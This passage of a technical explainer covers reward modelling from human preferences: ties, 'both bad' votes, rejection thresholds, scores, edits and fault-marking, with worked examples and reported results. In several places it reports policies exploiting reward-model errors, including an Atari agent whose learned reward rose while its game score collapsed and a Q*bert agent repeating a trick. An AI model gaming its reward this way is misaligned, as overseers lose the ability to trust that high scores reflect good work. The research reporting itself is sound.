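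The rule that policy training does not need the constant also has an exception. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes subtracting a reference value from each score and then taking the logarithm of the logistic function, log σ. Raising a response from two units below the reference to one unit below adds 0.81 to the transformed reward, while raising it from two units above to three adds only 0.08. Training then concentrates on responses that are not yet good, and adding the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness favours responses that are good on both. But the reference value determines what counts as good, so if it is the score of a typical response from a weak policy, a response only has to beat that score to count as good.

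### Scoring responses better than any in the data

Suppose annotators compare only summaries that cover at most two of the eight points, and the fuller summaries are also longer. A reward model could then predict every choice from either the number of points or the number of words. These two methods would give different results for a short, complete summary or a long, padded one, but no pair in the data contains either. Recording the shortfalls as 6 and 7 would not show which method is right, since a score based on length could fit those numbers too. A list of the missing points would help much more.

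A reward model's wrong guess can be harmful in policy training because training pushes the policy toward high scores, including those that no annotator's choice supports. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that unfamiliar inputs are a more serious problem for the reward model than for the policy, because more training can sometimes repair the policy if the reward model is still accurate. In the paper's Atari example, when a new agent was trained from scratch against a fixed reward model, its score according to the reward model rose while its score in the game plummeted.

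Poor examples can nevertheless be enough. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, took 12 recordings of partly trained agents playing each of eight Atari games. They ranked the recordings by game score, trained a reward model on pairs of clips with a Bradley–Terry loss, and trained a new agent to maximize the learned reward. The new agent beat the best recording in seven games. The researchers also checked whether the learned rewards tracked the true scores on play much better than the recordings, and found that they did in five games. These are some of the results:

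| Game | Best recording | New agent | Did learned rewards track better play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Yes |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Yes |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poorly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poorly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poorly |

In Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games without a clear winner. Those rewards may have fitted the recordings, in which the agents always lost and the better ones presumably held out longer. In Q*bert, the agent scored highly by repeating a trick it had found, so its score is not evidence that the reward model had learned what good play looks like.

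These games were a favourable test in some ways. The 12 recordings showed agents at different stages of improvement and had a single correct ranking, so clips from any two of them could be compared to train the reward model. Preference data for language models is mostly isolated pairs of responses from similar policies. Better play in a game like Breakout also produces more of the same visible result, whereas a good answer to a medical question may differ from a mediocre one in ways that two bad answers don't differ from each other.

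A theorem from the same group, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), shows how the reward model's errors affect whether a policy is guaranteed to outperform the examples. The guarantee holds if the examples fall short of the best possible performance by more than the sum of two terms, one for imperfect training of the policy and one proportional to the reward model's largest error. A policy that perfectly maximizes the learned reward can fall below the best possible result by at most twice that error. If the example summaries cover 1.5 points on average and the best summary covers eight, such a policy will beat the examples as long as every score is off by less than 3.25 points.

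The guarantee is easier to meet when the examples are poor, because there is more room for improvement. But meeting it requires only a response better than those examples, and a summary covering two points would be enough. The largest error is also measured across all responses, including those unlike any in the data, where poor pairs do the least to prevent errors.

The same paper proves that comparisons can narrow down the possible reward functions very quickly. If each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining possibilities, seven comparisons rule out more than 99% of them. But pairs of poor responses from one policy are far from random. If the longer summary wins every time, for example, the hundredth comparison rules out little that the first did not.

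Bai and colleagues tested how far high reward model scores could be trusted for language models. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one of them. Early in training, both reward models gave the policies similar scores. Later, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policies were exploiting its errors. The test would miss errors that both reward models shared, including any caused by a lack of good responses in both halves.

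Reward models may be less accurate on better responses for reasons besides scarce data. Bai and colleagues also suggested that good responses may be harder to judge, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

An experiment in *Chasing the Tail* varied the quality of the examples directly, but it used rubrics (lists of weighted criteria) instead of a reward model trained on choices. A language model refined each rubric after seeing either a pair of good responses or a pair of great ones. The researchers measured how often the rubrics agreed with an AI judge about which of two responses was better, counting ties as errors.

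| Rubric | Accuracy on pairs from a stronger model | Accuracy on pairs from a weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| After one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| After one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |

The great pair helped most with the stronger model's responses, and the good pair helped slightly more with the weaker model's. This supports the idea that comparisons improve scoring most for responses similar in quality to those compared, but the differences are modest.

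The obvious remedy is to add better responses to the data, which developers can do by collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that the policy exploited reward-model errors less with each round, but that the gains began to level off after three rounds. Developers can also use responses from a stronger model, though results have been mixed. In *Chasing the Tail*, adding 5,000 such responses did not help a Bradley–Terry reward model guide the policy. The paper notes that other projects had succeeded with far more, up to 20 million.

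The new responses also need to connect with the old ones. Pukdee and colleagues show that choosing each winner from a larger set of candidates makes the winners better and the margins wider, but leaves fewer comparisons among middling responses. Such data may make it easy for a reward model to distinguish an excellent response from a poor one, yet provide little evidence about the steps between them. Pukdee and colleagues recommend choosing the source of responses so that many fall between the ones the reward model will later have to distinguish.

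## Letting annotators grade the preference or reject both responses

Developers who have only poor responses to compare can still let annotators say more than which one is better. An annotator could state how much better the preferred response is, call the two equal, or reject both. None of this requires the annotator to write or score a good response. But grades and ties only compare the responses with each other, while a rejection compares both with a standard.

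### Recording how much better one response is

The annotators who worked for Wang and colleagues graded each preference as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". The team coded these grades as a strength, m, of 1, 2 or 3, and tried two ways of using it. The first comes from Meta's Llama 2 project and puts the strength inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

Here d is again the winner's current lead. The second is the team's own and multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength, which has the same effect as showing the reward model the pair m times:

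scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

Suppose the reward model already scores the winner one unit above the loser. The ordinary loss is then 0.313, and training raises the winner's score with a force of 0.269. With grades, the numbers become:

| Annotator's grade | Margin loss | Force on the winner's score | Scaled loss | Force on the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (m = 1) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
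| Better (m = 2) | 1.313 | 0.731 | 0.627 | 0.538 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.807 |

Both losses push harder on pairs with a strong preference, but the margin loss keeps pushing for longer. Once a "much better" winner leads by five units, the force is still 0.119 under the margin loss and only 0.020 under the scaled loss. The margin loss in effect treats each grade as worth one unit of reward, a figure the developers chose, not the annotators. The scaled loss only makes some pairs count more than others when the network cannot fit them all, and sets no target for the lead. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with each loss, and the scaled one scored 92.7% on RewardBench, against 91.5% for both the margin loss and the ordinary one.

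Giving important pairs more weight partly addresses Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, which concerns policies that cannot improve on every prompt at once. But three grades allow only a small range of weights. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction was worth 500 times as much as each improvement in spelling or style, whereas the scaled loss counts a "much better" pair only three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators what they would pay for the better response, which puts no such limit on the range.

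A grade still does not record how far either response falls short. In the eight-point example, an annotator would presumably choose "slightly better" whether the two summaries cover two points and one or eight and seven. Every number in the table's first row would then be the same for the two pairs, because both losses contain only the difference between two scores. Wang and colleagues' annotators did use the grades to express differences, and their graded preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings.

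### A tie between good responses and a tie between bad ones

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability at all. The statisticians Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967, reasoning that judges cannot perceive very small differences and will declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds some threshold α. If response A leads response B by d, their model gives

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

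P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets α to the logarithm of 3, about 1.10, so that two responses with equal scores tie half the time. A response that leads by one unit then wins 47.5% of comparisons, ties 41.5% and loses 10.9%. With a lead of five units, only 1.8% of comparisons are ties. The training loss for a win is −log σ(d − α), where d is the lead. This is the margin loss with the same margin for every pair. The training loss for a tie is new and pulls the two scores together.

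When annotators have to choose and break their ties at random, two equal responses still get equal scores, but Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that the scores of unequal responses end up too close together. In the case above, annotators would prefer the better response 47.5% of the time and pick it by chance in half of the ties, so they would choose it 68.3% of the time. Bradley–Terry training would then give it a lead of 0.77 instead of 1. With this α, the error never exceeds 0.51 units, however large the true lead. Liu, Ge and Zhu also found that training with the tie model gave better results than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but AI models supplied the tie labels because few human datasets contain any.

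Developers who use DPO often throw tied pairs away, and Chen, Yang and colleagues found a reason to do so. For their translation tests, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation labelled as the winner, made the policy worse, and the same happened in a test on summaries. When they used a loss that allows for ties, adding the tied pairs did not make the policy worse.

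Tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the model it started from. For a true tie, the ideal DPO policy keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities the same as in the starting model. That is reasonable if both responses are good. If both are terrible, a developer would want both to become less likely, but the tie only keeps their ratio fixed.

The tie formula cannot separate these cases because it depends only on d. Two complete summaries have a 50% chance of a tie, and so do two summaries that each cover a single point. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a similar tie model into DPO and counted a pair as tied whenever an AI judge gave both responses the same quality score. In one of their examples, two correct answers about the ballet dancer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5. Two useless answers that both scored 2 would also have entered the training data as a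 tie.

### "Both bad" on public comparison sites

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, visitors can vote for either answer, declare a tie, or mark both answers as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% marked both answers as bad.

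Turning the votes into a ranking tends to erase the distinction. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu rated the models for their own analysis, they counted both kinds of vote as half a win for each side. The data company Scale AI runs a similar site with separate buttons for "both good" and "both bad". Yet its *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a ranking method that scores each comparison 1, 0.5 or 0, with 0.5 for a tie, so both buttons presumably count as 0.5. Two bad responses would then bring the models' ratings closer together by the same amount as two good ones.

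For a ranking this may be acceptable, since neither result shows which model is stronger. But a draw may not show that the models are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of comparisons from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots, where 30–40% of results were draws. Draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings than between models with very different ones. They were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on the rest, probably because both models got those right. Leaving draws out of the ratings improved predictions of later results, including draws, by a relative 0.5–3%.

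Tang and colleagues treated all draws alike, and their draw totals are high enough that they probably include the votes for "both bad". They found that draws were no more common on the hardest questions. Voters may still have rejected both answers more often on those questions, if they also declared fewer ordinary ties.

Some site owners do not want a "both bad" button. Atla's Judge Arena asks visitors to compare AI judges, which are models that grade other models' responses, by voting for A, B or a tie. In the discussion *Add "both bad" option*, the user ChuckMcSneed asked for a fourth option. A member of Atla's team replied that the existing three cover every case without overlapping. In Atla's view, adding "both bad" would lead to "both good", "both mediocre" and so on, which would complicate scoring and slow down voting.

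Users were not convinced. One had often seen both judges give 4 or 5 out of 5 to a response that deserved a 2, and had no way to report it. Another pointed out that if every model but one fails a hard task, all the failing models tie. The task's difficulty then shows only in comparisons with the model that succeeds, and only if there are enough of them.

Atla is right that A, B and tie are enough for a ranking. Its worry about endless further options is less convincing, because "both bad" adds only one judgement, whether either response is acceptable. Chatbot Arena has offered that option since April 2023 without adding a scale for how mediocre the responses are. A reward model could learn from this judgement, which a ranking does not need, but only if its loss treats a rejection differently from a tie.

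### Giving rejection a reward of zero

Rho and Lee treat rejecting both responses as a third option. Economists call this an outside option and use it to model shoppers who may leave without buying anything. Each option has a fixed reward, and the annotator perceives that reward plus random noise. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the chance that an option seems best is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With only two responses and no way to reject them, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

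The reward of rejecting is the quality a response needs for the annotator to accept it. Rho and Lee let it vary between prompts, because people tolerate small faults in a story that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. Subtracting it from all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives rejection a reward of zero. Since exp(0) is 1, the probabilities become

P(choose A) = exp(r(A)) / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

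P(reject both) = 1 / [1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

A response with a positive reward is now better than nothing, and one with a negative reward is worse. If annotators in the eight-point example accept summaries that cover at least four points, the poor pair has rewards of −2 and −3, and the good pair 4 and 3.

| Annotator's answer | Summaries covering 2 and 1 points | Summaries covering 8 and 7 points |
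|---|---|---|
| The fuller summary is better | 0.114 | 0.721 |
| The other summary is better | 0.042 | 0.265 |
| Reject both | 0.844 | 0.013 |

Under forced choice, the two pairs produced identical labels. When annotators can reject both responses, they reject the poor pair 84% of the time and the good pair about 1% of the time. Among annotators who do choose, 73.1% prefer the fuller summary in each pair, the same share as under forced choice.

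Letting annotators reject both responses also changes how training moves the scores. Suppose the reward model starts by giving both responses a score of zero. Under forced choice, a label raises the winner's score with a force of 0.5 and lowers the loser's with the same force, so their average does not change. In Rho and Lee's model, each of the three answers starts with a probability of one third. If the annotator rejects both responses, both scores fall with a force of 0.333. If the annotator chooses one, its score rises with a force of 0.667 and the other falls with a force of 0.333, so the average rises. Over many labels, a pair's average score comes to reflect how often people accept one of its responses.

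An annotator who rejects both responses does not record which is less bad, so 84% of labels for the poor pair contain no ranking. A single rejection also does not show how far below the line the responses fall. The rejection rate does, but it soon approaches 100%. For a still worse pair, in which one response covers one point and the other covers none, the rate would be 94%, and developers would need many labels to distinguish that from 84%.

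Developers must also keep the answers in the proportions the annotators gave, and Rho and Lee warn against balancing the data when one answer is much more common than the others. By their formula, discarding half of the rejections would raise every score by 0.69, so a summary half a point below the threshold for acceptability would appear acceptable. Wang and colleagues discarded all of their "Neither response is valid" answers, which removed the zero point altogether.

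The assumption about noise is also doubtful for some poor pairs. The model treats the noise in the two responses as independent, so adding a near-copy of a bad response makes the annotator more likely to accept one of them. An annotator who sees only the two-point summary would reject it 88% of the time. Adding a nearly identical summary should not change that rate, but the formula lowers it to 79%. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation and say that closely related responses would need a more complicated model.

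### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested their method on a language model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For each of 12,000 negative reviews, they then had it write two continuations of the opening. An existing program that detects sentiment scored every continuation from −1 to 1, and they defined anything above zero as acceptable. A simulated annotator added random noise to the two scores and to a zero that stood for rejecting both, then picked the highest of the three. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

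This test was favourable in that the simulated annotator followed exactly the formula that the reward model assumed. But it was also hard, because if the noise had the standard size in their model, the annotator would have rejected even the two worst possible continuations only 58% of the time, and the two best 16% of the time.

The researchers then used the reward model for best-of-N sampling and counted false acceptances, cases in which the selected continuation had a positive reward but a negative sentiment score. False acceptances rose from 104 with one continuation per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average sentiment of the selected continuations improved. Rho and Lee give the number of test prompts as 1,000, but the outcomes they list for each method add up to 2,000, so 210 false acceptances is a rate of either 21% or 10.5%.

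False acceptances increase because best-of-N sampling picks out the reward model's mistakes. Suppose all the responses to a hard prompt are bad, and the reward model wrongly gives 5% of them a positive score. A single response then has a 5% chance of passing. With 32 responses, there is an 81% chance that at least one passes, and sampling returns the highest-scoring one. On easier prompts, generating more responses also raises the chance that at least one is good.

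Rho and Lee raise the threshold as N grows. They collected the reward model's scores for responses to hard prompts, then set the threshold for each N so that the best of N responses would pass no more often than a single response passes a threshold of zero. In the example with a 5% error rate, only 0.16% of individual bad responses could pass the threshold for N = 32. In the experiment, the system generated 16 continuations and stopped if the best one scored above 0.60. Otherwise it generated another 16 and required a score above 0.75. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63.

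With the stricter thresholds, the system also refused more good continuations, 548 instead of 74, or about three more for every bad one it stopped. That may be acceptable for a medical chatbot that can pass the question to a person, but probably not for one that writes film reviews. With the threshold at zero, the same procedure was 22% faster than generating all 32 continuations, but it let through 225 bad ones.

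Rho and Lee used the same reward model throughout and changed only the thresholds and how they generated continuations. They did not train a second model on forced choices for comparison, so the fall from 210 to 63 is not evidence that a reject-both option trains a better reward model. The rejections gave the scores a zero point to start from, but a developer could also have found a threshold by having people mark some finished responses as acceptable or not.

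*ZeroPoint* (2026) suggests that training examples matter more than the scoring formula in teaching a model when to abstain. The paper presents a small model that picks whichever of several listed options fits a text, or abstains if none does. Fixing the zero level of its scores changed when it abstained but not which option it picked. Most of the benefit came from training on examples in which no option fitted, and a simpler model with "none of these" as an extra category did nearly as well on the same examples. A zero point in a reward model's scores should likewise affect when a system declines to answer, not which response it prefers, although *ZeroPoint* is not about reward models. The zero point could also supply the reference value for training methods that concentrate on responses that are not yet good enough.

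### What an annotator means by rejecting both

Rho and Lee's model assumes that annotators reject a pair because both responses fall below a fixed line, but on Chatbot Arena that line moved. Chen, Zheng and Zhu selected votes on pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that the developers had promised not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

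Harder questions probably don't explain the rise, since it remained when the researchers looked only at easy questions in English and when they followed individual voters, identified by network address. The most likely explanation is that people had become used to better models. We can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or looked more closely and noticed more faults.

In Rho and Lee's model, raising the acceptance line by one unit adds one to the log-odds of rejection. The change in those 14 pairs is about what raising the line by half a unit would produce, even though the later votes came, on average, only five months after the earlier ones. A developer who pooled rejections from two years would therefore be mixing different standards, while choices between the two responses would stay comparable. The standards of paid annotators with written guidelines might drift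 less than those of volunteers on a website.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also corrected for the drift by estimating it from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it from the votes on a given model. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do the same by mixing some fixed pairs of responses into every batch of work. For new data, the researchers suggest asking annotators for a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability on every comparison, which would also preserve the ranking that is lost when annotators reject both responses.

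A second problem is that people sometimes refuse to choose because the choice is difficult. In *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, the economist Georgios Gerasimou (2026) cites an experiment in which some doctors who were willing to prescribe the only available drug prescribed nothing when they had two to choose from. Each drug was good enough by itself, so the doctors cannot have refused because the options were unacceptable.

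Gerasimou's model raises the usual probability of choosing each option to a power greater than one. The results then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of choosing nothing. With a power of two, the probability of choosing the fuller summary in either example pair falls from 0.731 to 0.534, and that of choosing the other falls from 0.269 to 0.072, which leaves 0.393 for choosing nothing. This remainder is the same for the poor pair and the good pair, and it is largest when the two responses are equally attractive.

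If annotators behaved entirely like this, their rejections would show how close the two responses were, as ties do, and would give no information about absolute quality. In practice, annotators may have both motives. A separate tie button gives undecided annotators an alternative, and the wording of the reject-both option can make clear that it is only for responses that nobody should receive.

### Judging each response, or comparing answers to different prompts

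A label for each response, added to the comparison, can also fix the zero point. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a cost model for harmfulness alongside the reward model to separate people's judgments of harm from their judgments of helpfulness. Annotators label each response as safe or unsafe in addition to making the usual comparison.

Such a label can be treated as a comparison between the response and the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero. If c is the model's cost for a response, the loss is −log σ(c) when the annotator marked the response unsafe and −log σ(−c) when the annotator marked it safe. Training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

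The same idea works for acceptability in general. With the threshold at four points, annotators would mark the two-point summary unacceptable 88% of the time and the one-point summary 95% of the time, and they would still record which was fuller. The developer pays for three judgements per pair instead of one, and the threshold can drift, as it can with a reject-both option.

Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which requires no acceptance line. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, so an annotator could judge which of two responses better meets its own request. Suppose again that the two pairs of summaries describe different documents, so that choices within each pair cannot rule out rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for both. If annotators compare the seven-point summary of one document with the two-point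 summary of the other, 99.3% of them should choose the seven-point summary, whereas the false rewards predict only 26.9%.

With enough comparisons of this kind, the whole dataset would share one unknown constant instead of having a separate one for each prompt. A developer would still need some judgement of acceptability to set a threshold, but the same threshold could then work for every prompt.

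Sun and colleagues argue for the method on the grounds that it makes labels more accurate. Annotators make more mistakes when responses are similar, as two responses from the same model to the same prompt often are. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in quality. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average quality of responses varied as much between prompts as quality varies within a prompt, comparing across prompts would double the overall variance and raise the share of pairs labelled correctly to 72.5%.

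They tested this with six language models and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In place of human annotators, they used an existing reward model, with added noise, to label 40,000 pairs for each reward model they trained. In best-of-500 sampling, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts selected better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts.

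Comparing responses across prompts helped most when the same-prompt pairs differed little in quality. In one version, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and compared the two in the middle of the ranking. Same-prompt comparisons then often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparisons across prompts worked much better. When the researchers compared the best and worst of the ten instead, the advantage shrank. Developers usually have randomly chosen pairs, which differed in quality about as little as the middle pairs.

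Best-of-500 sampling ranks responses to a single prompt, so it cannot show whether the method also made scores comparable between prompts. The gains must have come from better rankings within prompts. The simulated annotator also had an easier job than a person would, because it only had to compare two scores it already had. A person would have to decide whether a decent summary of a contract is better than a slightly clumsy apology to a neighbour, and might instead judge which request was more interesting.

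## Measuring each response against a desired output

A contract summary and an apology to a neighbour are hard to compare because they serve different purposes. Annotators could instead record how far each one falls short of a response that serves its own purpose properly. Every prompt would then have the same zero point, a response that needs no improvement. Developers have tried to capture this shortfall with scores, edits, marked faults, written critiques and checklists. Some of these labels still become ordinary preference pairs before the model is trained on them.

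### Scoring a response against a standard

The simplest label is a number. The annotator compares one response with a written standard or a reference answer and gives it a score, s. The reward model trains on each response separately, by reducing the squared error between its reward and that score:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Suppose the two pairs in the eight-point example summarize different documents, and annotators score each summary as minus the number of points missing. A reward model trained on choices might have settled on rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 for both pairs. Training on scores would correct them:

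| Points covered | Annotator's score | Current reward | Squared error | Force on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | 0.5 | 42.25 | −13 |
| 1 | −7 | −0.5 | 42.25 | −13 |

The two-point summary won its comparison, so training on a forced choice would raise its reward, with a gradient of 0.269. Training on the score lowers its reward, with a gradient 13 times as large as the one that lowers the complete summary's reward. The rewards of both summaries in a pair fall by the same amount, so the better one stays one point ahead. Training stops when the reward matches the score, or the average score if annotators disagree. If three annotators give a summary −6, −6 and −3, its reward settles at −5.

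A reference answer can make scores much more useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on medical questions, using an AI judge's score from 1 to 10 directly as the reward, with no separate reward model. They tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading checklists written by physicians. The policy scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that was given only the prompt and the response, and 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer. A policy trained to imitate expert answers scored 20.4%, so in this test, at least, expert answers helped more when used to score responses than when used as examples to imitate.

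In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues warn that reducing a complex text to one score can be hard and ill-defined, and that scores may not distinguish outputs of similar quality. A score of −6 also does not show which six points the response is missing.

### Editing a response until it is acceptable

An edit records what is wrong with a response by fixing it. The annotator changes the response until it is acceptable, the dataset keeps both versions, and a program counts the changes. The usual count is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For example:

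- Response: The meeting moved to Tuesday at the library.
- Edited version: The board meeting moved to Thursday at the library.

The annotator inserted "board" and replaced "Tuesday", so the edit distance is two. Dividing by the eight words of the response gives a normalized distance of 0.25. A reward model can learn to predict this distance by minimizing squared error, as it would when learning to predict scores, and the policy can then learn to keep the predicted distance low.

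The choice of divisor matters more than it may seem. Suppose each point in the eight-point summaries takes ten words, and the annotator completes each summary by adding the missing points:

| Points covered | Words added | Divided by the response's length | Divided by the finished version's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 70 | 7 | 0.875 |

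Each pair differs by one point. Dividing by the finished version's length gives both pairs a margin of 0.125, but dividing by the response's own length gives the good pair a margin of 0.14 and the poor pair a margin of 4. A reward model trained on the second set of margins would mainly learn to tell very short summaries apart.

In *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) counted edits to machine translations in order to evaluate the systems, not to train them. They had people correct a system's translation until it was fluent and had the right meaning, then divided the number of edits by the length of the reference translations. Moving a phrase counted as one edit, regardless of its length or how far it moved. Annotators needed three to seven minutes per sentence.

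According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators chose between two responses and stated how strong their preference was. For some prompts, they then improved the chosen response, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. The reward model learned to rank the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Meta did not use the size of the edit, and it dropped the margin term it had used for Llama 2 because the term helped less as the data grew.

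An edited response is useful even when both originals are poor. If an annotator completes the two-point summary, the reward model trains on a comparison that the original pair could not provide, with an eight-point summary ranked above a two-point one. Meta's procedure for tool use, in which the model calls programs such as search engines, came closest to this. Annotators normally chose between two messages, but if both had major problems, they edited one instead, and the conversation continued from the corrected message.

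### One edit as a demonstration, a preference and a cost

Users edit responses too, not just paid annotators. Someone who asks an assistant to draft an email will often fix the draft before sending it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train a model on these edits. The model can imitate the edited text, as in supervised fine-tuning. It can learn to prefer the edited text to the original, for example with DPO. Alternatively, a second model can learn to predict the edit distance, which the policy is then trained to reduce.

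Imitation works best when users edit thoroughly. Let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a response into the best possible one. Misra and colleagues assume that users are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how often an ideal policy would produce each. They prove that editing then shrinks the distance between the policy's responses and the ideal policy's to at most 1 − γ times its original size. At most a tenth of the distance remains if γ is 0.9, but up to nine-tenths can remain if γ is 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same kind does not remove the remaining distance.

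Training on preferences avoids that limit, because the edited text only has to be better than the original. Under the same assumption, the chance that one version is the edited one follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower expected edit cost in place of higher reward. But the pairs must cover the differences that separate good policies from bad ones. Learning from the edit cost should need the least data when the pairs miss those differences, partial edits make imitation unreliable, and the cost is easy to predict. It also requires a starting policy that produces good responses reasonably often.

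Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preferences on summaries and emails. A language model simulated a user who edited each text to suit hidden style preferences, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A thorough user applied every relevant preference, while a partial user applied only some. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much a thorough user changed its new responses. The table gives edits per word of response, so lower is better.

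| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation improved summaries a lot after thorough edits and hardly at all after partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO did better than imitation on summaries after partial edits, but after thorough edits it made them worse than no training did. Policies trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the repetition before counting edits. Combining the DPO and imitation losses worked best on summaries,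 but on emails with partial edits it did much worse than DPO alone.

Misra and colleagues did not test the method that measures shortfall most directly, training a policy to reduce predicted edit cost, because the version they had analysed was difficult to implement. They used the cost only in the last row of the table, where a program tried the trained policies in turn and learned which one's responses needed the fewest edits. The results support using edits as a source of better examples, but they do not show whether edit distance is a good reward.

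Partial edits would also distort that reward. If a response has five faults and the user fixes two, the recorded distance covers only those two. It measures how far the response is from the version the user stopped at, which may be well short of what the user wanted.

### Marking faults for the model to repair

Annotators may find it easier to point out what is wrong with a response than to rewrite it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight the parts of each response that they liked or disliked and to tick reasons from a list. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. The language model that had written the response then revised it, fixing the disliked passages one at a time from the beginning of the response to the end.

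A response with five disliked passages produces a chain of six versions. Each two consecutive versions form a preference pair, with the later one marked as preferred. The researchers compared training on these pairs with training on the annotators' ordinary choices between two responses and with several other ways of using the revisions. Four people then judged 263 comparisons between the resulting models' responses, and the researchers converted those judgements into Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players.

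| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Two original responses, ranked by an annotator | 1465 |
| Original and a version with the first fault fixed | 1525 |
| Original and the fully revised version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The last method led ordinary choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. With so few judgements, the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Besides using different pairs, the models trained on revisions had first learned to imitate the fully revised responses and were trained with a different preference loss. Imitation alone did not improve on the original model, so it probably does not explain the whole gap.

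Most of the gain came from fixing all the faults. The intermediate versions added little, and the difference between the last two rows is well within the margin of error. This fits the view that the most useful thing an annotator can do with a poor response is help produce a better one. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that marking faults took little extra time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark faults and choose a winner, compared with 419 seconds just to choose. They had to read both long responses carefully either way.

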